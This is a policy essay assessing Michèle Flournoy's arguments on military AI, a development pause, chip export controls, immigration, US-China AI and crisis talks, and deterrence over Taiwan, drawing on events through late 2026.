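In 2023 some researchers wanted to pause AI development because they feared its dangers. Flournoy replied that a pause was impossible and that trying one would be a mistake. These claims need to be assessed separately, because a pause could be possible but still unwise.

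Flournoy gave three reasons why nobody could stop American progress in AI. The mathematics is available everywhere, many people have the skills to build models, and curiosity and profit give them strong reasons to do so. These points are true and would make a ban on AI research very hard to enforce, but she left out computing power. Developers train the most advanced models on large numbers of specialised chips in big data centres, which a government can find and regulate. It could therefore pause work on those models alone, even though the mathematics is widely available. Commercial pressure makes such a pause politically difficult but not impossible.

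The US government showed in 2026 that it could intervene. In June it barred foreign citizens from using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The ban covered some of the engineers who had built the model, and the government lifted it two weeks later. In August officials told the largest developers that the government would review new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. These measures restrict access and release, not development, so they do not prove that a pause would work. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the reviews exempt open models, which users can customise and many of which are Chinese. This gives Flournoy's argument some support, because American rules have limited power over a model that people elsewhere can copy and run.

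Her second claim was that if China overtook the United States in AI, the PLA could operate at a pace US forces couldn't match and do more damage to American networks and infrastructure. The same argument dominated the debate in 2026. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, opponents inside and outside the administration answered, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months. Trump had already dropped a draft order for safety reviews of new models in May, partly because he believed a 90-day review would help Chinese competitors.

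The harm a pause would do depends on how the military uses AI. If the United States stopped training new models for six months and China did not, Chinese developers might catch up. On the battlefield this might matter little at first, since neither military has fully absorbed the models it already has, and the Pentagon could spend the six months putting existing ones to use. Flournoy's case is strongest in cyber operations, where a new model can be put to use quickly enough for a short lead to matter. Within months of Anthropic announcing Mythos, US officials were testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

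Flournoy was arguing against stopping American progress. Her reasoning applies less to a pause that China also observed, though the two governments would have to agree on one and find a way to verify it. Others who take the competition seriously also want some cooperation. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, Raimondo (2026) argues for beating China on the technology while working with it on the risks. She was commerce secretary when the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China.

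### Safeguards and the cost of speed

Flournoy worries that a military AI system could mistake a civilian for a target, or that planners could follow advice from a model whose reasoning nobody understands. She also worries that software tested for one situation could fail in another, and that an enemy could tamper with data so that a targeting system picks out a civilian vehicle instead of a military one.

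The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under these principles, staff should use careful judgement, limit unintended bias and keep their methods open to audit. Defence leaders have also said that operators must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Flournoy thought this a sound basis, but she also wanted companies to tell the Pentagon where their training data came from, and said they might have to meet strict standards for data protection and cybersecurity. She wanted the department to test models more thoroughly, make sure it can explain their behaviour, and be open about what it will not use AI to do.

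She presents these safeguards partly as a way to go faster. If an AI system made a terrible mistake in combat, troops would stop trusting the technology and Congress might suspend it. But she admits that speed and safety can conflict. The risks of slowing down are unacceptable, she wrote, "but so are the stakes of racing ahead without needed precautions".

The conflict is hard to resolve when it comes to explainability. Flournoy says users and developers should fully understand how a model behaves, and that this should not stifle innovation. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber official, says in the US-China Business Council's *Assessing the US-China Tech Competition* that people are still trying to figure out how AI works and that each new generation has surprised researchers. Applying Flournoy's rule strictly would therefore exclude the most capable models, but relaxing it would admit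 the opaque systems she warns about. She doesn't say which outcome she would accept. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly.

Flournoy expected the Pentagon to set limits for its suppliers, and her essay offers no way to settle a dispute in which a supplier tries to set limits for the Pentagon. Such a dispute arose in February 2026, when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance or for weapons that no human controlled. Hegseth replied that such decisions belonged to the government, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

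She also wrote that the Pentagon had forbidden AI in its nuclear command-and-control systems, which overstates the published policy. The Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That rules out a machine that could launch weapons on its own, but AI could still help with tasks such as early warning. Rhombus Power's work for Strategic Command, which Flournoy praised in the same essay, is close to such a task.

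### Chips and decoupling

Flournoy leaves computing power out of her argument about a pause, though it is central to US policy on Chinese AI. Her known views on the subject mostly predate that policy. In her 2020 testimony, she opposed wholesale decoupling from China, partly because blanket restrictions could also hurt the American economy. She wanted the Pentagon to approach export controls, Chinese investment and its own Chinese suppliers "with a scalpel, not a sledgehammer".

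When Flournoy discussed supply chains with Jordan Schneider in about 2021, she opposed moving all manufacturing back to the United States. But she thought the country needed a supply of semiconductors that did not rely on China, made either at home or by allies. She said the government could use research money and tax incentives to attract private investment.

Flournoy does not appear to have said publicly whether Nvidia should sell AI chips to China. A July 2025 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) urged the commerce secretary to block sales of Nvidia's H20. She did not sign it, although one of its 20 signatories listed an affiliation with CNAS, whose board she chairs.

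Her scalpel metaphor could be used to defend either a ban or licensed sales. Supporters of a ban could call it narrow because it covers only a few advanced products, while supporters of sales could say that licences with conditions are narrower still. In the same 2020 testimony, she said that under civil-military fusion, Chinese companies must share with the PLA any advance that has military uses. If so, a Chinese buyer's promise to keep chips away from the military offers little assurance, which strengthens the case for a ban.

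US policy has changed repeatedly since she testified. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that July in return for a share of the revenue. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy it, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. In December, Trump approved sales of the H200, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates is about six times as powerful as the H20. The January 2026 rules bar military use and limit sales to China to half the number sold to American customers, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

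Few of these chips seem to have reached China. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences granted by May that officials had marked "Approved, not shipped". In November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

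### Do the controls work?

The case for tight controls starts with the American lead in computing power. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if computing power alone decided the race. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, says in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that Chinese chips are a couple of generations behind, and that limits on chipmaking equipment hold China back. The 2025 letter adds that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China leaves fewer for American developers. Its signatories also expected the PLA to use H20s and the models that run on them.

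Opponents say the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their best competitor. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that Chinese companies would rather buy American chips and that the absence of those chips pushes local firms to develop replacements. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, hoped sales would discourage companies such as Huawei from trying so hard to catch up. Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on Asia in his first term and signed the 2025 letter, called that idea a "fantasy".

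Beijing's behaviour supports Pottinger on this point. It turned down the H20, and by mid-2026 it was steering its technology companies away from the H200 to help domestic suppliers. The controls may still have strengthened China's drive for self-reliance. Rhodium Group says in *Back to the Future* that they "turbocharged" it, but doubts that renewed sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese leaders wanted self-reliance anyway, and selling chips now will probably not change their minds.

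It is unclear how long the controls can delay China. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez accepts that they are useful only until China can make something as good. Eoyang thinks short-term controls might make sense if a brief lead in AI could become permanent. If the race goes on indefinitely, she says, they may push China to build a separate chip industry and weaken the trade ties that discourage war. That could undercut Flournoy's larger aim, since Chinese leaders with less to lose from a break with the United States would be harder to deter with threats of punishment.

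So far the controls have slowed China's chipmaking more than its AI. US experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer think China is probably years behind in making advanced chips but perhaps six months or less behind in the best models. Chinese developers may be using their hardware efficiently, buying chips on the black market or using American chips outside China. A narrow control on chip sales may not stop any of these.

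### Skilled immigration

In her 2023 essay, Flournoy wrote more about talent than about chips. She noted that China would soon produce nearly twice as many doctoral candidates in science and technology as the United States. America's advantage is that talented people from other countries want to work there, and she said half of Silicon Valley's start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. But US universities train foreign students who then struggle to stay in the country, and many Chinese graduates go home.

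Her main evidence is the 2023 lottery for H-1B visas, the most common visa for skilled workers. She wrote that the government selected 110,791 of 758,994 eligible registrations, or less than 15 per cent. These figures make the visa look scarcer than it was. Several employers could register the same person, so there were fewer applicants than registrations, and a second round that summer raised the number selected to about 188,000, though this was still only a quarter of eligible registrations.

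More visas could also carry a security risk, since Flournoy believes China steals technology and recruits Western experts. In 2020 she limited her proposal to foreigners who "pose no risks to our national security", which leaves the government to decide who poses such a risk. An overly strict visa officer may send a good AI researcher back to China, where the PLA could use that person's work through civil-military fusion.

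## Dialogue with Beijing and the dispute over whether deterrence lowers the risk of war

Flournoy treats talks with Beijing as part of deterrence, because a threat can change Chinese leaders' plans only if they understand it. In her 2020 essay, which Majalla republished, she asked Washington to reopen a sustained, high-level strategic dialogue. She wrote that every administration since Richard Nixon's had held one until Donald Trump's. The two governments would use it to explain their interests, look for areas of cooperation and manage their differences without conflict. She thought tactical discussions about trade were not enough.

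Her agenda for these talks grew. In 2021 she told Jordan Schneider that stability between nuclear powers now also depended on how they used cyber tools and behaved in space. She wanted to discuss all of this with China and Russia, though she admitted that it was tough to get either into an honest conversation. In her 2023 essay on military AI, she proposed talks with China on AI, modeled on Cold War arms control.

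During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union capped weapons, as with the 1972 limits on missile launchers, and reduced the risk of accidents with a hotline between their capitals and rules for warships that met at sea. Capping AI would be much harder than capping launchers, which satellites could count. A hotline or a set of rules requires less of both sides, and most of what Washington and Beijing have discussed since 2023 is this kind of risk reduction.

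### The case for restraint

Before the 2020 election, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, answered Flournoy's essay with *The China conundrum*. The paper describes her "credible deterrence" as a bid to restore American primacy. It argues that a country that insists on dominance can never have enough weapons, because methods of fighting keep changing. On this reading, Flournoy wants China to comply and never acknowledges that it might have legitimate security interests beyond defending itself from direct attack.

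Michael Swaine, a specialist on Chinese security policy, makes a fuller version of the case in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026). He accepts that competition has strengthened deterrence, but he thinks competition has become an end in itself, because Washington measures success by deployments, alliances and trade restrictions and has no picture of the relationship these should produce. Each side then plans for the worst, which gives the other more reason to do the same. He expects this to lead to repeated crises and possibly nuclear war, most likely over Taiwan. He instead wants a balance in which each side can deny the other victory, with political assurances tied to restraint that both can verify.

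Swaine's most striking evidence is a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise in the 2010s, with American and Chinese teams and US military funding. During a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. This deeply alarmed the Chinese team, which believed the carrier was now ideally placed to launch combat operations and harder to attack.

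This was one move in one exercise, and the players were not the leaders who would decide in a real crisis. Still, it shows a problem with Flournoy's plan to keep large bases out of China's reach, because Chinese officers could see this as preparation for an attack. The simulation also supports her case for talks, since American officials could explain such a move in advance. However, a suspicious Chinese government might not believe them.

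The Quincy Institute's reply overstates what Flournoy wants. She accepts that US forces cannot keep lasting control of the air and sea near China, which an advocate of dominance would hardly do, and her proposed dialogue would also cover Chinese interests. But the critics have found a real gap, because Flournoy explains at length what the United States should threaten and says little about what it should promise, for example on Taiwanese independence. Deterrence requires both, since a leader who expects to suffer whatever he does has little reason to hold back. The Quincy Institute's *U.S. Relations with China* proposes using American alliances to build confidence as well as to deter.

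### The case against agreements on AI

Other critics see the danger in Flournoy's interest in talks. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that an AI agreement would bind the United States far more than China, because American law would back a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They also argue that a slowdown would help China more, because China is behind in models and in the hardware that runs them.

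They also argue that neither government could check that the other was complying, because the same model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign without any change in inventory for an inspector to see. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of their paper that contains the verification argument.

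Their argument is strong against an agreement to limit what models can do but weaker against a limit on computing power, because chips and data centres are physical objects. Their own policy depends on governments tracking chips, though they concede that current enforcement has gaps.

The argument is weakest against a channel for warning the other side about accidents. If Beijing failed to report an accident, Washington would be no worse off than without the channel, unless American officials had come to rely on it. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials also value talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials would learn the same about the United States, so Washington would have to decide what its negotiators could disclose.

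### Would a threat to the whole fleet deter an attack or provoke one?

Bryan McGrath, a naval consultant whose clients include the US Navy, defended Flournoy's 72-hour example in August 2020. He liked that military staff could plan for it. The South China Sea has known boundaries, Chinese bases and shipping routes, so planners could work out what it would take to hit the ships there and list what US forces lacked. He also wanted Chinese captains to feel as constantly targeted as American captains already did in those waters. He called the result a "balance of terror", in which each side tracks the other's ships and assigns a weapon to every known target.

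Such a balance could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose Chinese commanders think that war is coming and that they could lose their fleet within three days. They have a reason to attack first and destroy the bombers, launchers and satellites that threaten it. American commanders who foresee this have a reason to fire before the Chinese do, even if neither side wants a war.

China would be less tempted to strike first if doing so would not save its fleet. Submarines and scattered missile launchers, which Flournoy favours, are hard to destroy in a single attack. Bombers on a runway are easier targets, and so are the battle networks that Chinese planners already intend to cripple first. The US threat to the fleet is therefore least likely to provoke a first strike if US forces can still find ships after losing many of their satellites.

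Nuclear weapons add to the danger. CSIS's *Dilemmas of Deterrence* says that China's nuclear build-up gives Beijing more credible ways to answer strikes on its territory, which supports Flournoy's wish for options that avoid striking the mainland. But her version of the threat includes sinking every Chinese submarine in the South China Sea, where China bases submarines that carry nuclear missiles. If US forces began sinking submarines there, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them and consider using nuclear weapons while they still could.

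A weak signal also has risks. *Strength vs. Confrontation* (Blane and Rose, 2026) begins with Secretary of State Dean Acheson's announcement in January 1950 that the United States would not get involved militarily on Taiwan. That month Acheson also left South Korea outside the line he said American forces would defend. North Korea invaded the South in June, and President Truman sent troops to Korea and a fleet to the Taiwan Strait. Historians disagree about how much Acheson's words influenced the decision to invade, but the United States fought where it had suggested it would not, which is the kind of miscalculation Flournoy fears.

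Flournoy's example is open to a legal objection, because the crews of merchant ships are usually civilians. Under the law of naval warfare, as experts set it out in the San Remo Manual of 1994, a navy may attack an enemy merchant ship that carries troops or otherwise contributes effectively to military action, but not simply because it belongs to the enemy. The converted ferries that Shugart describes would be legitimate targets while they carried armoured vehicles to Taiwan, but a container ship taking washing machines to Manila would not.

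Flournoy told Schneider that forces should distinguish military targets from civilians and respond in proportion. It is hard to see how they could do so while sinking every Chinese merchant ship in the South China Sea within 72 hours. She could limit the threat to warships and vessels taking part in an attack. This would weaken the threat as punishment but keep most of its value for stopping an invasion. Chinese leaders would also have less reason to fear losing everything they have at sea.

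### Blockade and quarantine

Flournoy's 2020 essay mentions both an invasion and a blockade of Taiwan, but the weapons she emphasises mainly sink ships. China could put pressure on the island without starting a battle at sea. For example, its coast guard could impose a customs quarantine, ordering ships bound for Taiwan to accept inspection and turning back those that refused. In a blockade, the navy would use force to stop ships reaching Taiwan, which international law treats as an act of war. CSIS analysts noted in 2024 that Beijing could apply a quarantine to a few ports or cargoes and tighten or relax it later. Shipping companies that complied would help China show that it controlled access to the island.

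In a quarantine, the Chinese ships are already in place and there is no landing force to stop. The United States must decide whether to push past the ships and perhaps shoot first. Chinese leaders would probably not believe a threat to sink their whole fleet over the inspection of a cargo ship.

A quarantine would still be risky for Beijing. CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade in 2025 and concluded that it would expose China to losses and danger, because both sides would be under pressure to escalate. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point in the games, since the island imports nearly all its fuel. War games can illustrate how a crisis might develop under chosen assumptions, but not how likely it is, and their players face no real consequences for escalating.

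These findings suggest that Taiwan needs larger fuel stocks, a sturdier power grid and a plan for escorting and insuring merchant ships. Flournoy's essays give these measures much less attention than weapons. Her proposal to help coastal states track vessels would be useful because governments could document what Chinese ships were doing and respond together. She also wanted the United States to help its allies resist coercion short of war, but gave few details.

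Preparing to defeat an invasion would also help Taiwan in a quarantine. Its government could hold out longer if it believed a landing would fail, because Beijing would have less to threaten it with. But deterring an invasion, the threat Flournoy emphasises, could also make a quarantine more likely, because Chinese leaders who expected a landing to fail might choose a quarantine instead.

### What talks have produced

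For about 15 years, American and Chinese scholars and officials discussed nuclear weapons in a semi-official dialogue, with the officials attending in a private capacity. The dialogue lapsed in 2019, when the Pentagon stopped funding it, and resumed informally in Shanghai in March 2024. According to Reuters, the Americans asked whether China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese participants said it would not, because they were convinced that China could win with conventional forces.

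Flournoy thinks Chinese overconfidence could start a war, so it was useful for Americans to hear that confident answer directly. But the participants who gave it could not speak for Xi, and they may have said what they wanted Washington to hear. Such talks also don't change a dangerous belief just by revealing it.

Beijing has repeatedly stopped or refused official talks. It cancelled several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments held arms-control talks that November, but China suspended them in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. This record is the sceptics' best evidence, because a crisis channel is of little use if one side closes it when a crisis begins.

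In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement created no means of checking compliance and, like the 2022 American policy, left room for AI in tasks such as early warning. It probably required neither side to change what it was doing. Its value lay in Xi's public acceptance of the principle. Within days, China's defence minister declined a meeting with his American counterpart. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described this as the first breakdown in military talks in a year.

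Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Negotiators also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

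At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to create the channel and to hold a separate AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Progress since then has been modest:

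- **Military crisis talks.** Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) names the participants as a principal director at the Pentagon and a Chinese senior colonel. A Chinese defence spokesperson said in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) that they had discussed how to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation".
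- **The memorandum.** Disagreements inside the US administration were slowing it in mid-November, according to Tserkovny (2026), in *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents*, a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post. Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December.
- **The AI channel.** Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two sides had held technical conversations but had nothing to announce, as Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. There was still no public sign by early December that the separate AI dialogue had taken place.

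Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target during a battle might break a rule covering any military decision but not one limited to major operations. Beijing does not appear to have published a matching account. The two leaders also disagreed in public about wider AI rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day they met.

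None of these steps requires the United States to give up a capability, so they could not yet have caused the harm Dodge and Hochberg predict. There is also no evidence yet that the talks have prevented an accident. The AI talks began inside trade consultations, which Flournoy thought too narrow a forum, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

### Testing the 2024 to 2027 window

By 5 December 2026, nearly three years into the period that Flournoy and Brown thought most dangerous, China had neither invaded nor blockaded Taiwan, though its forces rehearsed a blockade of Taiwanese ports in October 2024. The period has more than a year left. Their warning was also about risk, so a peaceful 2027 would not prove it wrong.

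William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

The peace so far has several possible explanations. Xi may have judged, as Flournoy hoped he would, that the United States would defeat an attack or impose losses too great to accept. He may doubt his own forces after removing many of their senior commanders, or fear the economic damage from a war. He may think he can get more from Trump by negotiating, or he may never have meant to attack in these years.

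A few years without war are only weak evidence that deterrence is working. Suppose the chance of an attack in any year were 5 per cent without effective deterrence and 2 per cent with it. The chance of three years without an attack would then be about 86 per cent without deterrence and 94 per cent with it. After those three years, someone who began 50 per cent confident that deterrence was working would be only 52 per cent confident. These percentages are invented, but any small annual risk gives a similar result.

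The war with Iran is a slightly better test, because it drained US missile stocks and drew weapons out of Asia. If Chinese leaders were waiting mainly for a moment of American military weakness, this looked like one, and they did not invade. That is modest evidence against the idea that their decision depends mainly on the near-term military balance. But an invasion takes months to prepare, and US submarines and anti-ship missiles may still have been enough to deter one.

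Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the Chinese leadership, such as a record showing that Xi considered an attack and dropped it because of what US forces could do.
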